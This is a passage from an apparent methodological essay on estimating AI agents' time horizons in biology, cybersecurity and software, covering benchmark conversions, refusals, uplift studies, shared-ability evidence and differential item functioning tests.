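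OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) comes closer to yielding a horizon, because it has many problems and an estimate of human time. Each of its 129 problems gives an agent a messy simulated dataset and requires a numerical answer that depends on a chain of judgments about the data. Outside reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7%.

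We can turn that score into a rough 50% horizon by treating every problem as equally long and assuming a slope:

| Assumed slope | Horizon if problems take 20 hours | Horizon if problems take 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.4 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 0.6 | 7 hours | 14 hours |
| 1.2 | 12 hours | 24 hours |

The estimate in the middle row looks similar to METR's software horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. But GPT-5.6 Sol came out more than four months later, so its software horizon may well be longer. The estimates in the table also differ by a factor of ten, and the human times behind them are uncertain. Koch and colleagues give a range of 10 to 40 hours for the same benchmark, which would halve the lowest estimates.

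The choice of problems lowers the horizon. OpenAI used its own models to make the problems harder during development. This tends to leave problems that are hard for agents relative to the time people need. In the model with two numbers for each domain, this raises $a$ for biology even if ordinary biology is no harder than software. BRIDGE's choice of tasks had the opposite bias in cybersecurity.

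Growth rates are just as sensitive to the assumed slope. OpenAI reports that GPT-5, from August 2025, scored below 5% when work on the original GeneBench began. If that score were for the same problems, the log-odds of success would have risen by at least 2.0 in under 11 months. The horizon would then have doubled about every 1.6 months with a slope of 0.3, every 3.1 months with a slope of 0.6, or every 6.3 months with a slope of 1.2. METR's latest doubling time for software is 3.6 months, so based on these results, the biology horizon could be growing faster than the software horizon, more slowly, or at the same rate.

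Timing people on GeneBench-Pro would remove some of the uncertainty. At 30 hours per problem, one attempt at each would take about 3,900 hours, about 1.5 times the total for all the human attempts behind METR's original suite. This would cost about $770,000 at the $200 an hour that OpenAI uses, and many experts might fail. It would be cheaper to have a language model estimate the times, as *WeirdML Time Horizons* did for a machine-learning benchmark, but such estimates were too long for hacking contests, and nobody knows whether they would also be too long in biology.

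Some tasks would have no human time under METR's rules because there is no successful attempt to time. For Anthropic's BioMysteryBench, up to five experts attempted each problem, and Vals AI reports that Anthropic labeled a problem "human-difficult" if none of them solved it. Leaving these problems out would hide any ability that agents have and experts lack, but assigning them long times would treat experts' missing knowledge as slow work.

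### Refusals and repeated attempts

Refusals complicate a biology horizon more than a software one, because many biology tasks could contribute to misuse. *BioSecBench-Function*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues, tested 22 combinations of model and scaffold on 111 tasks in which agents work out biological functions from experimental data. OpenAI's models refused 31% of attempts and xAI's refused fewer than 1%. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 with Anthropic's own coding scaffold, passed 50.3% of the attempts it didn't refuse, but 42.3% if refusals count as failures. With a slope of 0.6, that difference alone changes a horizon by a factor of about 1.45.

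Counting refusals as failures measures what an ordinary user can get from the product, while leaving them out comes closer to measuring what the model can do. Leaving them out can still make the score too high, because a model may refuse tasks that it would have failed. On tasks about how easily pathogens spread, Opus 4.8 scored 100% with one scaffold and 58% with another, partly because the first scaffold led it to refuse tasks that it attempted and failed with the second. SecureBio avoided some of these problems by also testing a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without trained refusals.

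A different problem in protein design is deciding what counts as one attempt. In November 2026, OpenAI tested whether its GPT-6 models could design small proteins that attach to a chosen target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding for all five targets. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), adds that 35 of the 322 designs bound, or 10.9%. The specialist model RFdiffusion reached 19% in its original paper. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, but specialist models supplied the sequences and helped choose which designs to test.

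So the success rate was 11% per design and 100% per target. If designs succeed independently at the average rate, an agent has about an even chance of at least one success in six designs. Whether a target falls within the agent's 50% horizon therefore depends on how many designs the evaluator allows. Anthropic's earlier experiment looks similar. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Claude, using existing specialist tools, produced 1,320 designs, of which 354 bound, with at least one success on 14 of 15 targets. Outside laboratories made and tested the proteins, so these experiments show only that agents can do the design work on a computer. Placing either experiment on a horizon chart would also require timing human protein designers on the same targets.

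### People with AI help

Studies of people using AI instead measure how much a model adds to what a person can already do. Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 novices to work on computer-based problems from eight benchmarks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices who could use AI models as for those who had only the internet. Accuracy was just over 17% with AI and about 5% without it, a ratio of roughly three and a half.

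AI help mattered most on the fragment-design task from ABC-Bench, where average scores were 0.78 with AI and 0.17 without. On a long virology design problem, novices with AI scored slightly lower than those without it, 0.53 against 0.58. Everyone in that part of the study had received the key scientific paper, which probably left less for the models to add.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison in a real laboratory. In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks that together model the production of a virus. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

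Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so it would probably have detected an effect as large as the one Zhang and colleagues found. There were signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group got further through most of the steps, and 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

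Both studies relied mainly on models from the first half of 2025, so differences between model generations can't explain much of the gap between their results. Although the participants and tasks differed, the comparison suggests that AI help can be much less useful for laboratory work than for biology tasks on a computer, at least for novices.

An agent's horizon would not predict either result. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices they were helping, so a person with an AI model can do worse than the model alone. In a laboratory, the person with a model could also do better, because the model cannot handle the cells. An evaluator who wants a horizon for people with AI help would have to measure it on those people.

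### What human time means at the bench

In software, a person is usually working for most of the recorded time, but laboratory work includes long waits, such as while cells grow or a machine processes samples. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions, or 156 hours, spread over eight weeks, or 1,344 calendar hours. The calendar time is 8.6 times the laboratory time, a difference of about 3.1 doublings.

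For an invented example, take a protocol that spreads three hours of hands-on work over five days, with waiting in between. Suppose also that a skilled person typically fails twice before it works, and each failure costs as much time as a success. The protocol's human time then depends on the rule:

| Rule | Human time | Doublings above 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on work, successful attempt only | 3 hours | 0 |
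| Hands-on work, all three attempts | 9 hours | 1.6 |
| Five eight-hour working days | 40 hours | 3.7 |
| Calendar time, successful attempt only | 120 hours | 5.3 |
| Calendar time, all three attempts | 360 hours | 6.9 |

Counting the protocol's five full days instead of its three hours of work lengthens it by 5.3 doublings. If every protocol had the same ratio of waiting to work, an agent with a biology horizon of three hours when only work is counted would have a horizon of five days when waiting is included. At METR's current doubling time for software, that shift equals 19 months of progress. With a slope of 0.6 log-odds per doubling, it equals 3.2 units of log-odds, about as much as the smallest estimate of the gap between software and computer use.

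The ratio of calendar time to working time also varies between real protocols. Suppose two protocols both include a 24-hour wait, but one needs one hour of work and the other needs two. The second takes twice as much work but only 4% more calendar time. If difficulty depends on the work, calendar time will barely reflect the difference, and $b$ will be wrong as well as $a$.

METR defines a horizon in terms of human labor, which supports counting only hands-on time. That seems the better rule for comparing biology with software, since METR wouldn't want a task to count as longer because a program took all night to run. But hands-on time doesn't capture everything that makes laboratory work difficult. An expert may need only a minute for a step that a novice fails at for weeks, because much laboratory work depends on tacit skills, such as keeping samples sterile or judging by eye whether cells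 are healthy, which people learn by watching and practicing. In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model.

METR leaves out failed attempts, which is reasonable if a failure mostly shows that the person lacked a skill. But in a laboratory, a competent person can follow a protocol correctly and still have to repeat it. Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts and let participants work on several tasks at once, so they did not treat the time to completion as a measure of how fast participants did any single task.

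The human time an experiment takes also depends on the laboratory's equipment. A robot can reduce an afternoon of pipetting to a few minutes of loading samples. Hong and colleagues gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory and left out the work of acquiring materials and setting it up. A real project would include that work, and it's unclear how long it would take an expert.

Expert estimates are a doubtful substitute for timing people. Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Novices found growing cells easier than the researchers had expected, and the later tasks much harder. People who misjudge which tasks novices can do may estimate experts' times more accurately, but the trial gives no reason to be confident that they would.

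### Biology on a computer and biology at the bench

Evaluations of computer-based biology may give results much like those for software because much of the work is programming. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues say that an agent can largely complete their tasks by writing code once it has the biological information. In GeneBench-Pro and BixBench3, agents also analyze data with ordinary programming tools, and a computer scores the results. Evaluators could time biologists on such tasks and fit METR's curve without changing the method.

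Whether the curve would have the same shape is less certain. A reviewer of GeneBench-Pro thought most agents failed because they weren't cautious enough about problems in the data. Wang and colleagues describe a similar failure on a task where two kinds of measurement conflict and the right answer is to wait for another experiment. Claude Opus 5 often named the missing experiment but drew a conclusion anyway, and it failed all eight attempts. A trap like this can make a short analysis harder than a long, routine one. If such misjudgments cause most failures, the time a task takes people will predict success poorly and the slope will be shallow, as it was for Mertens and colleagues' office tasks.

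In lab work, a model needs a robot or a person to carry out its instructions, so the result depends on the robot or person as well as the model. The o4-mini-high experiments succeeded with a robot, while most novices in Hong and colleagues' trial failed with or without AI. A time horizon measured in either setup would apply to the model together with that robot or those novices, and would be weak evidence of how the same model would perform when advising a trained virologist.

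NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) still describes the gap between what AI can do on a computer and laboratory work as a significant constraint. The gap matters when applying a time horizon to the biology thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks, because making a biological weapon requires laboratory work. A horizon from computer-based tasks could show how much of the design and analysis an AI agent can do, but it would leave out the growing, handling and testing done in the laboratory.

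## Whether one ability explains results in all three domains

Until someone measures a biology horizon, evaluators can only guess at it from agents' results in other domains. Even the most modest guess, that agents rank in the same order in biology as in software, assumes that one ability explains the results in both domains.

### One number for each model

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. The research group Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as between benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

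The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this agreement to give each model a single score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. If model $m$ gets a share $s$ of benchmark $b$ right, then

$$\log\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right) = \alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)$$

The formula describes each model by one number, its capability $C_m$, and each benchmark by two, its difficulty $D_b$ and its slope $\alpha_b$. The slope is how sharply scores rise with capability. This is close to item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 on this scale, and the original GPT-4 has 1.60. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts a score of 88% for GPT-5 and 23% for GPT-4.

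Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairs. They fixed the scale's zero and unit by setting one old benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. (The published index uses different numbers, with GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.)

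A single capability number per model fits benchmark scores well, explaining 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It also predicted METR's time horizons, with an $R^2$ of 0.85 between capability and the logarithm of the horizon. The median $R^2$ for individual benchmarks was 0.62.

But Ho and colleagues describe the single number as a simplifying assumption, and the good fit doesn't show that the assumption holds for biology or cyber. The benchmarks they used lean towards mathematics and reasoning. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so the group had to add 34 to build a separate cyber index. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialized model can score low despite being very capable in its own domain.

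The formula can also fail to reveal a second ability. If models had a separate cyber ability that always grew twice as fast as their general one, a cyber benchmark would get a steeper slope and a different difficulty, and the index would still fit its results perfectly.

### Why scores would rise together anyway

Newer models are better at nearly everything, so two unrelated abilities will look closely related in any dataset that covers several years. The following eight models are invented:

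| Released | Model | Software score | Biology score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | A | 25 | 15 |
| January 2025 | B | 15 | 5 |
| July 2025 | C | 45 | 25 |
| July 2025 | D | 35 | 35 |
| January 2026 | E | 65 | 55 |
| January 2026 | F | 55 | 45 |
| July 2026 | G | 85 | 65 |
| July 2026 | H | 75 | 75 |

The correlation between the software and biology scores is 0.95, and a single underlying dimension would explain 98% of their variation. Yet among models released in the same month, the software score does not predict the biology score. In the four such pairs, the better software model is also better at biology in two and worse in the other two.

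Subtracting the average score for each release date corrects for the shared trend. Model A, for example, is then 5 points above average in both domains, while model C is 5 above in software and 5 below in biology. The correlation between the software and biology residuals is exactly zero.

The raw correlation depends on the length of the period covered. It falls to 0.80 with only the four models from 2025. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations. METR's chart, for example, runs from a version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any benchmark would rank those two the same way.

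A score of 50% on a benchmark with 100 independent questions has a standard error of 5 points, which is as large as every residual in the example. The zero correlation between the residuals could therefore be noise, even if one ability explained all the results. Reducing the error to one point would take about 2,500 questions. Model size can also replace release date as the hidden cause of a correlation, because a developer's large model usually beats its small one at everything.

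Subtracting the trend may also remove real evidence of a shared ability. If bigger training runs raise one ability that helps in every domain, that ability causes the shared rise. An evaluator still needs the residuals to agree across domains to decide which of this month's models needs expensive biology tests. But a forecast of next year's biology results could work even if the domains depend on two separate abilities, as long as developers keep improving both.

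### Four models from the same season

A report by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) allows a small comparison with release dates held nearly constant. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives results for four models that came out between April and June 2026:

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 57.2% | 40.7% | 38.1% | 21.4% |
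| CTF-Archive (cyber) | 65.6% | 70.5% | 48.4% | 39.3% |
| PortBench (software) | 80.1% | 78.0% | 60.7% | 41.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 89.6% | 81.0% | 87.1% | 75.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 92.9% | 95.5% | 90.9% | 91.4% |

ExploitBench tests whether models can exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, CTF-Archive consists of hacking contest problems, and PortBench tests whether models can rewrite command-line tools in another programming language.

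The four models' scores show no sign of a boundary between software and cyber abilities. If the two were separate, benchmarks from the same domain should correlate more strongly with each other than with benchmarks from the other domain. But PortBench, a software benchmark, correlates at 0.90 with ExploitBench and 0.97 with CTF-Archive, which are both cyber benchmarks, and at only 0.68 with SWE-bench Verified, the other software benchmark. The two cyber benchmarks correlate at 0.78. Four models are far too few to settle the matter, and CAISI gave agents the same token budget on PortBench and CTF-Archive, which may explain some of the correlation between them.

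The comparison provides no evidence about biology. GPQA Diamond includes biology questions, but all four models score above 90% and the differences between their scores are within the margin of error.

### The jump in cyber ability

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organizations in April 2026, looks like a counterexample. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months). If one ability explained results in all three domains, Mythos Preview should have been about seven months ahead in software too.

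METR's time horizons can't be used to test whether one ability explains the results in all three domains, because Mythos Preview was too strong for the task suite. CAISI's results suggest that the model's jump covered only part of cybersecurity. It beat GPT-5.5 by 16.5 points on ExploitBench but trailed it by 4.9 points on the hacking contests. It also led by 8.6 points on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which in log-odds is about as large as its lead on ExploitBench.

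Epoch AI likewise traces much of the jump to a few benchmarks, mainly ones that involve building exploits or attacking simulated networks. It is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organizations rose to 262% above its 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

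Mythos Preview's results are reasonable evidence that skill at exploiting flaws can change independently of other skills. They are weaker evidence that cybersecurity as a whole depends on its own ability, because they differ as much within cybersecurity as between cybersecurity and software.

### How far open-weight models trail in each domain

Another test is to compare how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed models in each domain. If there is only one ability, and the best open-weight model has as much of it as the best closed models had four months earlier, its lag should be four months in every domain, regardless of how hard the tasks are or how fast the horizon grows. Lags that differ between domains are therefore evidence of separate abilities.

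At first sight they do differ. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores to put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best public closed models. Two months earlier, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that lag for GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. These are different models on different benchmarks, however. Estimates for the same model tell a less tidy story:

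| Model | Tasks | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 15 benchmarks in several domains | CAISI | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | CAISI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | AISI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | AISI | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber benchmarks | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General benchmarks | Raschka | about 3 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | New cyber ranges | AISI | about 4 months |

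CAISI is the only evaluator here to measure one model both overall and on cyber, and its results suggest the opposite, with a shorter lag on cyber. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on cyber, which puts it about six months behind overall and four on cyber. The overall score appears to include the cyber benchmarks, so the lag on everything else may be longer than six months.

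The two lags that AISI measured for GLM-5.2 are as far apart as Raschka's general estimate and Barry's cyber estimate, even though both of AISI's lags are for cyber. AISI treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls on a range because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. Losing track would probably affect long software and biology tasks too.

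For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the gap between domains depends on which date is used to measure its cyber lag. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) matches it to a closed model from June. The cyber lag is therefore about four months if measured to Kimi's release in October, five if measured to the publication of its weights in November, or nearly six if measured to the date of Raschka's calculation. Only the last would leave a large gap between domains.

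Estimates of how far open-weight models lag in general are no more exact. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months since January. But on the scores Epoch AI lists, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, falls between GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier.

Lags also depend on whether developers could prepare for the benchmark. Using standard benchmarks, Z.ai placed the coding ability of its model GLM-5.2 between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But on a private software benchmark that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* similarly reports a lag of about seven months on an unusual visual reasoning test, which asks about assembling IKEA furniture. If open-weight developers concentrate on popular benchmarks, their models will seem closer to the frontier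 on general scores than on new cyber tests, even if the same ability underlies both.

The only comparison for biology is rough. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 to be a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks. This doesn't suggest a separate biology ability, but "a few months" is vague enough that the lags in the two domains could differ a lot.

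Changes within one model are more informative about causes. According to Z.ai's *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and differs only in its later training. That training raised scores on the company's coding benchmark by 50% and more than doubled them on exploitation benchmarks, and Z.ai says cyber ability grew faster than it expected. The two gains may be about equal in log-odds, since doubling a score from 21% to 42% adds 1.0 and a 50% rise from 50% to 75% adds 1.1. If Z.ai mostly trained the model on coding, that training also improved its cyber skill, which is what a shared ability would produce.

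### How many dimensions analysts have found

Researchers use factor analysis and related methods to look for the fewest underlying dimensions that can account for a table of scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied one of these methods, principal component analysis, to the data behind the capabilities index. The first component accounted for about half of the variation in scores, and all its non-negligible benchmark weights were positive. The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. Models that scored high on it tended to have strong results on agent tasks and weak results on vision and mathematics, and the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude.

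The second dimension could reflect what Anthropic chose to train for. Epoch AI's later analysis, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), found the same software advantage in most generations of Claude, though the mathematics gap had shrunk to within a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

The analysis of Claudiness describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability determines performance on every task, so a developer who raises it improves the model at all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. The difference matters for biology and cyber because in the contingent world a developer could stop training for dangerous skills and expect them to level off while software skills kept improving.

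Changes in the rate of progress offer some evidence, because if one ability explained results in every domain, progress should speed up in all of them at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three measures, including METR's time horizons, but not on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers may not have trained for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models arrived, so an acceleration would be hard to detect.

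In the largest recent analysis, *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) used results from 1,000 open-weight models, 869 of them distinct, on 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions. They estimated one ability for science, technology and mathematics and another for all other subjects. The two abilities correlated at 0.965, but a statistical model with both predicted held-out answers better than one with a single ability. Much of the correlation probably comes from differences in size, since the largest AI models had tens of thousands of times as many parameters as the smallest.

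Even with a correlation that high, someone who chose the 50 best models by total score would miss about 22% of the 50 best at science and mathematics. An evaluator who uses software results to decide which models get biology tests would likewise miss some of the best models at biology, and probably more of them if the two abilities are less closely related.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that three dimensions explained 77% of the variation in 192 models' answers to eight safety benchmarks: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. These dimensions mostly describe behavior rather than capability, but refusals also affect biology and cyber scores. If evaluators count refusals as failures, strictness could show up as a second dimension in those domains even when a single ability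 explains performance on the tasks the models attempt.

No factor analysis published in 2025 or 2026 appears to cover agent tasks from software, cyber and biology together. CAISI's overall score comes closest, covering 35 models and benchmarks from software, cyber, science and mathematics, but CAISI assumed a single ability without testing whether there were more. The evidence for a shared ability is moderately good for software and cyber, where models released in the same season rank similarly in both, and nearly absent for biology.

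## How to run an invariance test on agent results

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a formal test of measurement invariance or differential item functioning (DIF) for time horizons across software, cyber and biology. METR compared domains in 2025 by estimating a separate horizon for each benchmark and looking at the results side by side. The methods for a formal test are decades old, though, and researchers have started applying them to language models.

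The closest precedent compares languages instead of domains. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about a hundred language models the same mathematics problems in 11 languages and the same exam questions in seven. They put each language on the same scale as English by using as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. Of the remaining questions, 48.3% of the mathematics problems and 31.8% of the exam questions were significantly easier or harder than in English. The average shift for the mathematics problems was 1.14 log-odds. If each doubling of task length changes the log-odds of success by 0.6, that shift is as large as the effect of making a task almost four times as long.

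Question difficulty was fairly consistent across languages, but how sharply each question separated strong models from weak ones varied much more. This casts doubt on comparing time horizons across domains, which assumes that one unit of ability adds the same log-odds everywhere.

### One regression for all domains

A mixed logistic model, which combines fixed differences between domains with random variation between agents and tasks, can test every level of invariance on the same data. Let $x_i$ be $\log_2$ of task $i$'s human time in hours, so that $x$ is 0 for a one-hour task and rises by 1 with each doubling. For agent $j$ on a task in domain $d$,

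$$\text{log-odds of success} = \theta_j + u_{jd} - \delta_d - (b + \gamma_d)\,x_i - \text{task noise}$$

Software is the reference domain, so $u$, $\delta$ and $\gamma$ are zero there. This means $\theta_j$ is the agent's software ability and $b$ is the difficulty that each doubling adds in software. An average one-hour software task has a difficulty of zero. The task noise has a family part and a task part, as in Nguyen and Fithian's model.

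| Term | What it tests | Example of a failure when $b = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| $u_{jd}$, agent by domain | Whether one ability explains both domains | With a standard deviation of 0.6, agents with equal software horizons have biology horizons that vary by about a factor of two either way |
| $\gamma_d$, domain by time | Whether each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty | At −0.3, the biology horizon doubles twice as often |
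| $\delta_d$, domain | Whether one-hour tasks are equally hard | At 0.6, the biology horizon is half the software horizon |
| Spread of the task noise | Whether tasks of one length vary equally in difficulty | If the standard deviation is 3 instead of 2, an agent with a 256-minute horizon at 50% has an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes instead of 20 |

An evaluator would proceed as follows:

1. Make a table with one row for each pair of agent and task, giving the number of runs, the number of successes, the human time, the domain and the task family.
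2. Fit the full model.
3. Remove $u$ and refit. If the model now fits significantly worse, the agents don't share one ability, and the software ranking may not hold in the other domain.
4. Restore $u$ if it was needed, and do the same with $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ matters, the gap between domains depends on task length, and no single ratio of horizons describes it.
5. If $\gamma$ is small, test $\delta$, and then test whether the domains can share one level of noise.

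Because $u$ is assumed to average zero across agents, any weakness that all agents share shows up in $\delta$. This is the identification problem again, and only anchor tasks can help with it. The evaluator should also plot $u$ against $\theta$. If $u$ rises steadily with $\theta$, ability in the second domain is growing faster than software ability, which $\gamma$ would not pick up.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, fitted a closely related model to coding agents. It divides each agent's ability into parts for the AI model, the scaffold and the pairing of the two. The data included 83,000 results from SWE-bench Verified, and standard software fitted the model in a few minutes. Removing the pairing term made the fit clearly worse, although the term's standard deviation was only 0.3 to 0.6 units of log-odds. If $u$ were about that large for biology, a change of domain would disturb the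 ranking of agents about as much as the pairing of AI model and scaffold does.

In Bulut's results, scaffolds at first seemed to explain 38% of the variation in ability, but 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so the analysis could hardly separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model. Among the 35 runs where models and scaffolds were properly crossed, scaffolds explained 14%. An evaluator would have the same trouble separating differences between domains from differences between agents if one laboratory ran its agents on software and another ran different agents on biology.

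Broken files can also distort the results. In one of Bulut's files, every task counted as a failure, although the run had a reported score of 69.6%. Including that file and one other would have raised the variance of the pair term from 0.29 to 1.67. In a comparison of domains, errors from a faulty biology file could easily be mistaken for evidence of a separate biology ability.

Fitting a straight line in $x$ can also cause false alarms. Suppose software and biology share the same conversion function, with the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's suite. If most biology tasks take under an hour and the software tasks range up to 30 hours, a straight-line fit will give biology a shallower slope. The evaluator can avoid this by matching task lengths across domains, or by fitting a shared curve and testing whether the domains depart from it.

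Finally, the statistical model has to treat the tasks as a sample. *New Report*, from NIST, the US standards institute that includes CAISI, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two AI models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not in the population, because the population comparison has to account for which questions the evaluator happened to choose. Invariance is a claim about biology tasks in general, so testing it requires the wider intervals that account for the choice of tasks.

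### DIF between groups of agents

Classical DIF methods compare groups of test takers on one question at a time. For agents, the groups might be closed and open-weight models. The comparison can show whether the groups' results depend on something besides the ability they share. It can't detect a difference in $\delta$ or $\gamma$, because if biology tasks are harder than software tasks of the same length, they are harder for both groups.

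The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts agents into bands of similar ability, compares the groups within each band, and pools the comparisons. Here is an invented case with 40 agents and one biology task:

| Ability band | Closed: pass | Closed: fail | Open-weight: pass | Open-weight: fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Higher | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

For each band, multiply the closed passes by the open-weight failures and divide by the number of agents in the band, which is 20. Then do the same with the closed failures and the open-weight passes. The common odds ratio is the sum of the first products over the sum of the second:

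$$\frac{6 \times 7/20 + 8 \times 4/20}{4 \times 3/20 + 2 \times 6/20} = \frac{2.1 + 1.6}{0.6 + 0.6} \approx 3.1$$

Among agents of similar ability, the odds of passing this task are about 3.1 times as high for closed models. By the usual convention, a ratio of 1.5 to 2 is moderate DIF and anything above 2 is large. But the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 12, so the data are compatible with no DIF. With 160 agents, four times as many, and the same pass rates, the interval would narrow to about 1.6 to 6.1, but METR's data cover 26 agents.

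Logistic regression does the same job without bands:

$$\text{log-odds of success} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 (R \times G)$$

Here $R$ is the agent's score on the other tasks and $G$ is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. The evaluator fits the model with $R$ alone, then adds $G$, then adds their product. If adding $G$ improves the fit, there is uniform DIF. If adding the product improves it further, the DIF is non-uniform. In the invented case, the odds ratio is 3.5 in the lower band and 2.7 in the higher one, so there is little sign of non-uniform DIF.

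The meaning of a gap between groups depends on $R$, the score used to match agents. Suppose the evaluator matches agents on their software scores, and closed models then do better than open models on most biology tasks. This suggests that the groups differ in biology ability, or that one group refuses more often. If the evaluator instead matches agents on the other biology tasks, the matching removes this general difference, and any remaining gap is specific to the task being tested. Matching on software scores is therefore the right choice for testing whether one ability covers both domains.

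*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues) used both methods to compare people with six chatbots on a chemistry test and a university entrance exam. Mantel-Haenszel flagged 46 of the 62 questions and logistic regression flagged 20. The researchers then reran the analysis 50 times with random groups of people in place of the chatbots, so that no real DIF existed. Mantel-Haenszel still flagged several questions in 8% to 10% of these placebo runs. Logistic regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam, and the few chemistry questions it frequently flagged barely correlated with the rest of that test.

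Zeinfeld and colleagues recommend logistic regression on this evidence, but part of the disagreement between the methods looks like a labelling error. Mantel-Haenszel also flagged all 20 questions that the regression flagged, but always in the opposite direction. On one chemistry question, 92% of students and 48% of chatbots answered correctly, yet the Mantel-Haenszel list counts it as a chatbot advantage. Anyone running these tests should first try the code on invented data where the right answer is obvious.

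Their design also counted repeated runs as separate test takers, a problem that matters more for agents. The 120 members of the chatbot group were 20 runs each of six chatbots. Runs of the same chatbot tend to agree, so the group contained much less information than 120 separate test takers would. The placebo runs couldn't reveal this, because the random groups consisted of different people. An evaluator should count each agent once per task, however many times it ran.

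### Linking domains through shared agents

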